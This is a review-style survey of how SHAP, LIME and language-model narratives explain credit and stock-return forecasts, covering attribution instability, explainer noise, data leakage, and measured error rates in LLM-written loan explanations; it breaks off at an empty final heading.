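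In practice, feature rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important. In a set of 32,581 loans, apparently the same data that Pratama and Tseng used, applicant age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

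They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% had a different top reason depending on the model, even with the same comparison group. Changing that group can also alter the reasons. The 43.2% figure is probably higher than a real lender would see, since few would enter five kinds of income separately.

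### Noise from the explainer

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanations of the same applicant can differ between runs even when the model has not changed. Patel (2026) measured this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* by explaining 120 predictions several times each. The model used US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP, and LIME's values for age varied about five times as much as Kernel SHAP's. Kernel SHAP had an advantage because it ran the model on about 60,000 altered inputs per explanation, against 5,000 for LIME. The three most important features were usually the same in both runs.

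Patel calls the variation between identical runs a noise floor. When he rounded ages into bands, LIME's value for age changed by more than this floor in only two of six tests. Without the repeated runs, a reader might have attributed the other changes to the rounding.

Taking more samples reduces this kind of noise. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026), raising the number of LIME samples from 100 to 5,000 made the explanations vary less. Stability also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest on German credit data and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted model.

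SHAP can be noisy too. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and redrew the 100 reference borrowers for each run of Kernel SHAP. On 45,000 credit records, the top feature for a neural network's prediction differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. Patel's results were much steadier, possibly because he seems to have kept the same reference people between runs.

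An explainer can give consistent results and still be wrong about the comparison the lender intended. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the reference borrowers with a short summary made by clustering them. This made runs agree much more closely, but the top three features for the same credit records often differed from those calculated with the full reference data.

Different explainers can also disagree about the same model. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on credit data and reports that all three agreed about loan duration and credit amount. They agreed only partly about age, where Kernel SHAP showed almost no effect except among the youngest. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked 11th in SHAP. A LIME weight is a slope, while a SHAP value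 is a share of the gap between a prediction and the baseline, so the rankings can differ even if neither explainer is noisy. Pratama and Tseng also ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, which may account for some of the difference.

### Telling the two kinds of instability apart

A lender can separate explainer noise from real differences between models by changing one thing at a time. If it reruns the explainer on the same model, applicant and reference group, any change is noise. If it retrains the model and the explanation changes by more than that noise, the new model probably works differently, and a faithful explanation should change too. For example, the interventional values for a model that uses only input A differ from those for a model that uses only input B, but both sets are exactly right.

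Caraker and colleagues ran this test on neural networks fitted to medical data. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. When they repeated Kernel SHAP on one network, 11% of pairs were unstable. When they retrained the network, 87% were. Hwang and colleagues found that whether retraining or rerunning the explainer matters more depends on the data. Retraining generally mattered more on 988 German credit records, and rerunning the explainer mattered more on the 45,000 credit records, probably because models retrained on more data differ less.

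The test cases must stay the same too. When Caraker and colleagues fixed them in another experiment, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. A fund that retrains on new prices has a further problem, because the market may have changed.

### What a lender or fund can report

The first step is to reduce explainer noise by using exact TreeSHAP where possible and more samples otherwise. A wide range is of little use if a few more minutes of computing would narrow it. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but hides the variation without reducing it. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical models for every seed if each tree sees all the records and features, but the feature rankings still changed when they trained it on different subsets of the data.

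The lender can then refit the model, say 25 times, and report how closely the explanations agree. In the bureau example, it would be useful to report that card use contributed +1.0 in every refit, while bureau A's share of that ranged from 0 to 1.0. A fund could report that its momentum measures together added between 0.2 and 0.4 points to a forecast return and were the largest group in 22 of 25 refits. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming the correlated features, giving the group's total and stating how often the order within the group flips.

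They also propose averaging importance over many models, and give a formula for the number needed to keep the chance of a wrong order to about 5%:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the average difference in importance between two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across refits. If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.05, the lender needs 17 models. As Δ approaches zero, the number of models needed grows without limit, and reporting a tie is more sensible.

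Averaging explanations across refits can misstate the reasons for an individual decision. The average of the A-only and B-only explanations gives each bureau 0.5, which is false for either model alone. It would be true if the lender made its decisions with the average of the two models' log-odds, because averaging the models' outputs also averages their SHAP values. A lender that uses only one model should explain that model and report the refits separately as evidence of how much the explanation depends on the training run.

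## What explanations of price and return forecasts show

Tomorrow's share price is usually close to today's, so forecasting the price approximately is easy, but forecasting the return with any accuracy is hard. SHAP values can be exact for both forecasts, but those for a price forecast look far more informative than they are.

### Explaining a forecast of the price

Suppose a share has averaged $100 over several years, with a standard deviation of $15, and moves by about $1 a day in an unpredictable direction. A model predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. Its squared error is about 1, and the variance of the price is 15², or 225. R-squared, the fraction of the variation that a model accounts for, is therefore 1 − 1/225, or 0.996. A trained model would rarely learn this rule exactly. It would forecast today's price plus or minus a few cents, and would get the direction of the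 next day's move right about half the time.

If a model's forecast is always the latest price and the share is at $120, SHAP correctly attributes the whole $20 above the average to the latest price and nothing to any other feature. But a trader needs a forecast of the change, which is the same forecast minus today's price. That difference is always zero, so every SHAP value is zero too.

| | Forecast of the price | Forecast of the change |
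|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 225 | 1 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
| R-squared | 0.996 | 0 |
| SHAP value of today's price | +$20 | 0 |

A model with real skill could have almost the same chart. Suppose a tenth of each day's change carries over to the next day, and the model has learned this. After a $2 rise to $120, SHAP attributes +$20.00 to the price and +$0.20 to the day's change. The change gets only 1% of the attribution, but any trading profit comes from it, so an analyst who simplified the model by dropping the feature with the smallest attribution would remove the source of that profit.

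Ahmad, Hadiyanto and Sanjaya (2026), in *An Explainable Hybrid Long Short-Term Memory and Extreme Gradient Boosting Framework*, forecast the daily share price of one Indonesian company, Aneka Tambang. They combined XGBoost with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. They reported an R-squared of 0.94, which is doubtful because their results table gives 0.78 at best. Directional accuracy was about 0.49, no better than a coin toss. Their SHAP analysis found that price-based indicators dominated. The $100 example would lead us to expect this, since a forecast of a price level has to start near recent prices whether or not the model has any skill.

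Yachou, Abahman and Hakimi (2026), in *Designing an LSTM-Based Model for Financial Asset Forecasting Using Machine Learning*, forecast Apple's closing price with an R-squared of 0.95. SHAP attributed the most influence to the latest 10 to 15 days, which they interpret as market memory and short-term momentum. A network that averaged the past two weeks' prices would produce the same pattern even in a market with no momentum. The LSTM's forecasts were off by 3% on average. Apple's price usually moves by less than 2% in a day, so repeating the last close would probably have been more accurate. They also report that the model predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with errors larger than the usual daily moves.

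Treating patterns in a model's behavior as facts about the market can also hide a fault in the model. In *Evaluating Transparency*, Valensky and Mohaghegh trained three models on daily S&P 500 data from 1982 to 2023. For one, a convolutional neural network, SHAP and LIME both gave no weight to the latest day or to trading volume. The researchers suggested that slightly older data might predict the index better.

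The network's design offers a simpler explanation. Its first layer combines two neighbouring days and two neighbouring columns at a time, which turns the six columns of data into five. The next layer keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block and, on the usual settings, discards the fifth column, the only one that includes volume. If the input covers an even number of days, it also discards the only row that includes the latest day. In that case the network could not have used volume or the latest day, however useful they were. Valensky and Mohaghegh treated the agreement between SHAP and LIME as a reason to trust the model's behaviour. The two methods probably described the network correctly, but their results reflected a design flaw rather than a pattern in the index.

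### Ranking many shares by their next return

Fund managers mostly need to know which shares will do better than others. Researchers therefore fit one model to thousands of shares, with a row for each share in each month, and ask it to forecast the next month's return. The usual measure of success is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the realised returns:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

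Here n is the number of shares and d is the gap between a share's forecast rank and its actual rank. If a model ranks five shares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and they finish 2, 1, 4, 5, 3, the squared gaps add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.

Real models score far below 0.6. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) needed a return model whose explanations a language model could put into words. They fitted models to 30 characteristics of US shares, such as past returns and trading volume, using data from 1995 to 2009, and tested them on data from 2012 to 2023. The monthly rank correlation between forecast and realised returns averaged 0.017 for linear regression and 0.036 for XGBoost. Squaring the XGBoost figure suggests that its forecasts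 accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the ranks of realised returns.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, report a much higher 0.119 for Chinese shares. Their data began with 3,632 shares and 13 features. For 55 months up to June 2019, they refitted XGBoost each month to the previous 60 months and forecast whether each share would beat the median. The AUC was 0.547, only slightly better than chance.

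That small edge adds up over thousands of shares. Buying the top fifth and short-selling the bottom fifth (borrowing and selling shares in the hope of buying them back for less) gained 2.38% a month before trading costs, and 1.38% if each round trip of buying and selling cost 1%. Chinese rules restrict short-selling, so Han and colleagues present these figures as a measure of the signal. The top fifth alone beat the average share by 1.48% a month. The gap with the American result may come partly from the Chinese market, where individuals do about 80% of the trading, and partly from the data. Han and colleagues left out companies that had since delisted, while Kim and colleagues included the returns of delisted shares.

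Han and colleagues then measured importance in two ways. They averaged the absolute SHAP values over all the test months, and they removed each group of features, refitted the model and recorded the change in AUC.

| Features | Share of total SHAP | Change in AUC without them |
|---|---|---|
| Past return over 3, 6 and 12 months | 27.2% | −0.0032 |
| Turnover (how heavily a share trades) | 16.5% | −0.0037 |
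| Company size | 16.4% | −0.0092 |
| Profitability | 14.7% | −0.0051 |
| Valuation ratios | 10.7% | +0.0009 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | +0.0004 |
| Latest month's return | 6.5% | −0.0015 |

Past returns, turnover and volatility together received 58.2% of the SHAP total, and this group ranked first in all 50 industries studied. Kim and colleagues cite similar American evidence from Goswami and Uddin's study of 166 characteristics, in which momentum (a share's past return) and trading features contributed heavily.

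Han and colleagues describe the 58.2% as a share of predictive power, but absolute SHAP values measure only how far a feature moves the forecasts. Dropping all three past returns lowered AUC by just 0.003, probably because turnover and volatility carry some of the same information. Size was much harder to replace. The model did slightly better without the valuation ratios. The AUC changes are so small that another random seed might reorder some of them, though the importance of size seems less likely to change.

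### Attributing errors and profits

An analyst can divide the forecast error, rather than the forecast, among the features. The model that forecasts +0.5% on odd dates and −0.5% on even ones had a squared error of 4.25. Without the date, it would forecast the average, zero, and have an error of 4.00. The date therefore adds 0.25 to the error, so it makes the forecasts worse. Neither SHAP nor permutation importance showed this.

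*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) applies the Shapley formula to the error on later data, so that the features' contributions add up exactly. In its forecasts of US inflation, the features that mattered most to the fitted models were often not the ones that contributed most to accuracy. Simulations suggested that overfitting and lasting changes in the economy could both cause such a mismatch.

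A feature can also change a model's forecasts without changing the profit from trading on them. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points to every share's forecast when interest rates fall. SHAP attributes 0.5 points of each forecast to the interest rate, but the ranking of the shares stays the same, so the rate has no effect on a portfolio that buys the top fifth and sells the bottom fifth.

In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) attribute the performance of a whole portfolio to groups of company characteristics. They used XGBoost to forecast monthly US share returns from 207 characteristics in 20 groups, and tested the forecasts from 1973 to 2021. Their software adds the groups one at a time in a random order. After each addition, it recomputes every forecast, averaging over past data for the groups still missing, then rebuilds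 every month's portfolio and calculates the Sharpe ratio. This ratio is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A group's contribution is the average change in the Sharpe ratio when it is added.

A model with no features cannot rank shares, so the researcher has to choose a starting portfolio. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the whole US market, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47. Their model's portfolio had a ratio of 1.80, and the contributions of the 20 feature groups add up to the difference of 1.33. Risk, earnings, momentum and seasonal momentum (the tendency of shares to repeat their returns from the same month in earlier years) together contributed 0.86. Sales and ownership characteristics reduced performance. Neutralising one group at a time and measuring the loss takes less computation, but it often gave substantially different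 results.

Trading costs can turn a feature's contribution from a gain into a loss. Suppose a signal earns 0.020% a day but makes the fund trade half its portfolio's value daily. If trading costs 0.05% of the value traded, the fund pays 0.025% a day and loses money on the signal. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) found such features in daily trading strategies tested from 2006 to 2024. The strategies bet that a share will return to its usual relationship with similar shares. Some fast-moving signals barely affected the overall positions but caused a lot of trading, particularly during market stress.

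Liang and colleagues calculate how much the Sharpe ratio would change if the fund strengthened each signal slightly, rather than dividing up the ratio itself. Most estimates for a single feature in a single year are uncertain, and about 10% pass a 5% significance test. Since 5% would pass by chance if no feature mattered, up to half of the passing estimates could be false positives.

The estimates remained useful in the following years. Liang and colleagues weakened the signals that had hurt performance after costs and strengthened those that had helped, without retraining the model. With estimates smoothed over time, a neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from less trading, as daily turnover fell from 26.7% of the portfolio to 13.0%, which saves about 1.7% of the portfolio's value a year at their assumed cost. The signals' effects on turnover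 persisted strongly from year to year, so the attributions forecast the fund's costs better than its returns. An XGBoost model traded less, and when they averaged its attributions with the neural network's, its gain came mainly from higher returns before costs.

Whether a feature helps can also depend on the performance measure. In *Explainable Performance*, Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) divided several measures of a car-loan model's performance among its features, and some features' contributions changed sign from one measure to another. A fund that reports a feature as "helpful" should therefore name the measure, the period and the assumed trading cost.

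### When importance changes between market periods

A single ranking of variables over a long test period can hide large changes in their importance. In the portfolio that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues studied, the risk and momentum groups typically made large positive contributions up to 2002 but often negative ones afterwards. Earnings, investment and seasonal momentum contributed throughout. Kim and colleagues describe similar work by Jenett and colleagues on property funds, where the importance of key variables differed between the 2008 financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic. But importance does not always shift this much. In the Chinese data, behavioural signals ranked above valuation ratios in every year from 2015 to 2019.

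To track a model over time, Kim and colleagues calculate each feature's share of the month's total attribution:

Share of feature j = Aⱼ / (A₁ + A₂ + …)

Aⱼ is the average absolute SHAP value of feature j over all the stocks that month. A feature's share of the total can change even when the model doesn't, so a new share isn't evidence of a new model. Suppose a fixed model forecasts 0.5 × momentum + 0.5 × value, with both features averaging zero and typically 0.8 away from it. Each has a 50% share. In a crisis, past returns spread out, and momentum is typically 2.4 away from zero. Its share rises to 75%, although the formula hasn't changed. Converting each characteristic to its rank within the month, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do, removes this effect. If the fund also retrains the model every month, the new shares may reflect a new model or just a different random seed.

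Monitoring tools divide along the same line as the attributions. According to Kim and colleagues, a method called explanation shift compares the distribution of current SHAP values with an earlier one, while Lundberg and colleagues track each feature's contribution to the model's error. Explanation shift gives a result immediately, but error tracking has to wait for the returns. For a model that stays fixed, they detect different problems:

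| What happens | SHAP values | Error by feature |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum becomes more extreme | Change at once | May not change |
| A supplier's data feed freezes | Stop changing for the frozen features | May rise once returns arrive |
| Momentum stops predicting returns | Do not change | Rises once returns arrive |

The last row describes the change that costs a fund the most, and SHAP values alone cannot detect it. Tracking forecast errors is also a slow way to detect it. The monthly rank correlation of the American model averaged 0.036, with a standard deviation of about 0.067. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve, the model would have a negative month about three times in ten while working normally. An average of 0.036 would be two standard errors above zero only after about 14 months of results, so a fund would need at least a year to notice that the model had stopped working.

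Kim and colleagues also tested whether changes in SHAP shares help predict market returns. For each month, they found the five earlier periods with the most similar six-month changes in SHAP shares and used the market's next return in those periods as a forecast. These forecasts missed the actual return by 4.00 percentage points on average, compared with 4.04 for forecasts based on five periods chosen at random.

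### Which part of the past mattered

To apply SHAP to a model that uses a sequence of past days, an analyst must decide what counts as one feature. A network that takes six variables over 60 days has 360 inputs. If it forecasts volatility from the average size of the last 20 daily moves, SHAP may give each of those days 0.05. Together they contribute 1.0, but an unrelated input with a SHAP value of 0.3 ranks first in the chart. Several methods avoid this by switching larger blocks of the input on and off together.

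| Method | What SHAP treats as one feature | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | One variable on one day | 360 |
| TimeSHAP | One day | 60 |
| Vector SHAP | One variable's whole history | 6 |
| WindowSHAP | A block of, say, ten days | 6 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Related variables over a stretch of days | Perhaps 5 |

The best way to group a model's inputs depends on the question. García-García and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a country will default on its debt. For such a model, WindowSHAP can show whether the forecast responds to a gradual decline over the past year or to a shock in the last week. Dynamic WindowSHAP uses narrow windows around critical events and wide ones elsewhere. Vector SHAP suits an analyst who wants to compare variables. In forecasts of volatility in Korea's KOSPI share index, it ranked groups of foreign markets consistently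 and ran faster than ordinary SHAP.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) derives the blocks from the data. It first measures the dependence between each pair of variables and groups the closely related ones. Within each group, it splits the history on days when the distribution of the data changes. One block might contain price and volatility over the last 15 days, and another might contain volume over the whole period. The method then applies the Shapley formula to the blocks, using random orderings of the blocks. In simulated data with known patterns, it recovered the patterns 24.4% better than the best alternative. It also ranked first on all four real data sets, one of them financial, in a test that deletes the most important parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

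The cuts depend on the history that the software is explaining, so Monday's forecast might have three blocks and Tuesday's five, which makes the method a poor choice for tracking importance from day to day. The software also has to fill in the blocks it switches off. If it replaces ten days of prices with the $100 average while the share trades at $120, the network receives a 17% crash followed by a 20% recovery. Replacing ten days of returns with zero gives a flat price, which is unusual but possible, so these methods are safer on returns than on prices. They also estimate how much each period adds to the forecast, whereas attention weights show only how a network averages its internal values.

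Separate SHAP values for each day help show the shape of the relationship between an input and the forecast. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) calculates a SHAP value for each past return in a neural network that forecasts prices and trades, and compares them with those of a linear model. For a linear model, plotting a past return's SHAP value against the return itself gives a straight line. A bend in the network's plot shows an effect that the linear model misses, for instance if large price moves tend to reverse and small ones tend to continue.

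### Faults that explanations can expose

Attributions are probably most useful to a forecaster for finding mistakes. The most expensive mistake is leakage, where the training data include information that investors did not have at the time. Suppose a company's quarter ends on 31 March and it publishes its profits on 10 May. If the database files the profits under 31 March, a model making an April forecast will use figures that were not yet public. Its accuracy in tests will be excellent, and SHAP will probably attribute a surprisingly large share of the forecast to recent profits. Han and colleagues put the typical AUC of forecasting models at 0.53 to 0.56, so a score of 0.65 should itself arouse suspicion.

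An analyst can check a suspect feature by delaying it another month and refitting the model. A real signal should weaken a little, while a leaked one should lose most of its value. Han and colleagues delayed their profitability figures by a quarter but warned that companies filing close to the deadline might still cause leakage. They therefore refitted the model without those features, which lowered the AUC by 0.005 and the Sharpe ratio from 2.23 to 1.89. This shows that most of the result does not depend on the suspect data, though it doesn't rule out leakage.

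Some leaks are harder to find because no single feature carries them. Scaling every feature by its highest value over the whole data set leaks a little information about the future into every column. Leaving out companies that later delisted removes rows from the data, so the problem doesn't appear on a chart of features. Han and colleagues argue that this omission doesn't affect their importance rankings, but that seems optimistic. Their model favours small companies, and delisted companies are often small ones that failed. A model trained without them may overestimate small companies' returns, which would also inflate the importance of size.

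Explanations can also show that a model relies too heavily on one input. Valensky and Mohaghegh found that permutation importance gave 88.6% of a decision tree's total importance to the adjusted closing price, while SHAP and LIME ranked the ordinary closing price first. The two prices are usually identical for a share index, so which one the model uses depends on chance during training. For an individual share, the adjusted price can leak future information, because data suppliers revise past adjusted prices whenever the company pays a dividend. The 2015 figure in a file downloaded today reflects dividends paid since then.

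### What a faithful explanation leaves out

A SHAP chart shows how a model reached its forecast, not why the share rose, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the American model forecasts a 1% return and the share gains 12%. The SHAP values explain how the model reached 1%, but not the other 11 points. Gaps this large are normal, because that model's typical error was about 17 percentage points a month. The 1% itself is based on past patterns, so momentum may have raised the forecast without affecting the share's return.

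The attributions also do not show that the model will make money. They describe a formula or its past results, and a market can change while the formula stays the same. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that their portfolio's performance tended to weaken after 2002, though it still beat the market.

A model fitted to pure noise can also have a faithful explanation that makes economic sense. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression of 120 months of returns on 30 columns of random numbers. On average, the regression will appear to explain about 25% of the variation in returns (30/119). If the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one column will pass a 5% significance test. The SHAP values will be exact. If the columns have names such as "three-month momentum" and "price to earnings", a reader will see a ranked list of familiar causes, and only the results on later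 data will show that the model cannot predict returns.

Noise is most likely to be mistaken for an economic effect when finance has a theory that would explain an effect of either sign. The Chinese model gives higher forecasts to heavily traded shares, which a reader could explain by saying that investor attention pushes prices up. If the model had favoured thinly traded shares, the reader could have said that investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are hard to sell. Han and colleagues cite both lines of research, along with earlier Chinese evidence that high turnover lowers later returns, the opposite of what their model learned. Their results on later data are far too strong to be noise, but the plausible story adds little to that evidence.

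An analyst can test an explanation chart by shuffling the returns among the shares within each month, refitting the model and explaining it again. The shuffling destroys any real relationship between the features and the returns, so if a portfolio manager finds the new chart as sensible as the original, the manager's approval is not evidence that the original reflects the market.

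## Explanations written by language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Researchers use language models to explain forecasts in two ways. In the first, a separate model such as XGBoost makes the forecast, and the language model only puts that model's SHAP values into sentences. A bank can check these sentences against the SHAP values. In the second, the language model makes the forecast itself and gives its own reasons. These come without SHAP values to check them against, so the bank has to test them by experiment.

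### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Kim and colleagues asked language models to describe how each feature's share of the total SHAP attribution in their model of US stock returns had changed over six months. The largest language model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each factual claim had to cite a numbered piece of evidence so that software could check it.

The language model received the evidence in stages. Suppose momentum's monthly shares were 12%, 11%, 13%, 12%, 14% and 15%, while volatility's fell from 13% to 11%. At the first stage, the model receives only these numbers. At the second, ordinary code adds the change in momentum's share (+3 points), the slope of a line fitted through its six figures (+0.66 points a month) and the label "increasing". At the last, the code also adds that momentum overtook volatility.

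| Evidence given to Qwen3-32B | Claims matching the evidence | Trends correct | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and current SHAP values | 0.910 | – | – |
| Plus six months of raw shares | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
| Plus calculated changes and trends | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| Plus which features overtook which | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Plus similar past periods | 0.989 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

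Adding the raw history made the claims less accurate, because the language model then had to work out the trends itself. A larger model didn't solve the problem. With the raw history added, the largest version of Qwen3 did worse than one with a quarter of its parameters, which scored 0.826. It is much safer to do the arithmetic in code and leave only the wording to the language model.

The score covers only the machine-readable list of claims that came with each narrative. The software did not check the prose itself. As a partial test of the prose, Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read 400 narratives without seeing the evidence. It identified the correct direction of the trend in 399.

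Neither check tests whether the SHAP values accurately describe the XGBoost model, or whether the model's forecasts match the market. A sentence reporting that momentum's share rose from 12% to 15% gets full marks no matter how poorly the model forecasts returns. A reader could also mistake a true sentence about the model for information about the market.

Including similar past periods made the narratives more appealing but no more accurate. Ten people interested in investing, none of them experts, rated the narratives 3.62 out of 5 with these periods and 3.16 without them. They also rated the narratives with these periods as more useful for decisions, although forecasts based on similar periods had been barely better than forecasts based on random ones. Each person judged only two cases, so the size of the gap in ratings is uncertain.

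### Errors in generated credit reports

Pratama and Tseng tested a more common design, which restricts the prompt but doesn't check the output. They audited one explanation of their combined credit model, written by Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% probability of default.

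| Factor | Combined SHAP and LIME score | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text was fluent and gave the right risk band, but it reversed three signs and left out the main factor. It also cited age, which was not among the main drivers in the prompt. An applicant who believed it might try to earn more instead of taking the obvious step of asking for a smaller loan. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's general associations, such as venture lending being speculative, overrode the figures. One case from a small model can't show how often this happens.

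Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured error rates in narratives written by five language models. For each of 100 refused applicants in a set of German credit records from the 1970s, the models received the applicant's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each narrative for comparison with the SHAP table. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

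| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

If the errors were independent, a letter giving three reasons would have all three directions right 94% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models, and 22% of the time with GPT-4o mini.

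Most of these errors make the explanation sound more sensible. In 86% of the wrong directions across this and three other data sets, the explanation presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The German records contain three features that sound bad but lower the credit model's estimate of risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were correct 80% to 94% of the time. A loan officer reading the letters would probably not notice these errors, because the false explanation sounds more plausible than the true one.

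The errors were also more common for women than for men. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main reason regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was the true main reason for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the main reason correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. Hiding the applicant's sex generally doesn't remove such gaps, because the errors come from the other features.

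Software can catch many of these mistakes. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the text names only features supplied in the prompt, that each direction it states matches the sign of the attribution, and that it mentions the largest factor. If a narrative fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the prose, compares them with the SHAP table and feeds any mismatches back as corrections.

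Asking another language model to rate an explanation is a poor way to check whether it is faithful to the forecasting model. Lukassen and colleagues had two language models rate 660 explanations of electricity forecasts. Explanations written from SHAP values averaged 4.28 out of 5, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. On accuracy, which the instructions defined as agreement with the supplied attributions, the scores were 4.53 and 4.49. The accuracy scores were high even when there were no attributions to agree with, so the ratings appear to reflect plausibility instead of faithfulness.

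### When the language model makes the forecast

A language model can also estimate risk directly from a description of a company or borrower, without training on past cases. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested whether such models can explain how they make these estimates. They asked four small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to predict bankruptcy among 7,027 Polish companies, repayment of 79,206 loans, and which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would lose their licences within a month.

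AlMarri and colleagues gave a language model the feature names and values for each row of data, and it returned a probability. They calculated SHAP values for 250 rows per task. They labelled a feature's effect neutral if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was between −0.1 and 0.1, positive if the correlation was higher, and negative if it was lower. Separately, they asked the model whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect.

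| Language model | Average AUC | Explanations matching SHAP | Matching when asked for a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Two of the models did about as well as guessing, which would match a third of the time. AlMarri and colleagues think the models' answers followed associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt.

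The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. They were asked what impact a feature would have on the classification task, which they could have taken as a question about bankruptcy in general and not about their own calculations. They were also asked about each feature separately, without any particular company's data. The SHAP values were approximate, calculated with only five reference points and four random orders per row. The models are small and date from 2024. The results are good evidence against using these models' answers to describe their own behaviour, but they show little about the explanations that larger models give for individual forecasts.

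Forecasting share prices from news is harder still. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) tested 480 cases covering 20 US companies and six forecast periods. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored each article as good, bad or neutral for the share. The system gave more weight to recent articles and to events likely to affect prices within the forecast period. It consistently failed to beat simple baselines and was particularly weak at predicting falls.

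Karaoglu and Gowda's system explained each forecast by applying LIME to the words of influential articles, measuring each article's contribution and generating a written summary. The explanations came from these separate methods rather than from the forecasting model's description of its own reasoning. They report that measures of evidence quality distinguished more reliable forecasts from less reliable ones, which could help an analyst decide which forecasts to ignore.

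A persuasive explanation can hide how little a forecast predicts. In *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) gave ChatGPT 5 a 90-day Bitcoin chart and asked for a seven-day forecast with reasons. ChatGPT put the current price at $112,100. Citing rising lows and nearby support levels, it forecast a most likely close of $112,000 to $113,000, almost no change, within a range of $108,500 to $114,500. The price closed near $117,000, outside that range, and the main forecast was about 4% too low. Isufaj and colleagues count the forecast as correct with an error of 1.3%, but they measured the error from the top of an alternative scenario to which ChatGPT gave a 25% chance.

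A language model's reasoning can look good without leading to better trades. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) had several language models debate how to allocate a portfolio. Long debates could lower returns because the models gradually came to agree with one another, even when their reasoning received the highest quality score. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that reasoning errors recurred across models, prompts and test periods, although the models did many tasks correctly.

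Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested language-model agents' reasons for trading against later prices. The agents read the news after 409 sharp falls in large US shares, judged whether each fall was an overreaction and decided whether to buy. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash considered almost every fall an overreaction and bought after 96% of them. The shares that the agents thought had fallen too far didn't reliably outperform the others over the next 20 trading days.

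### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

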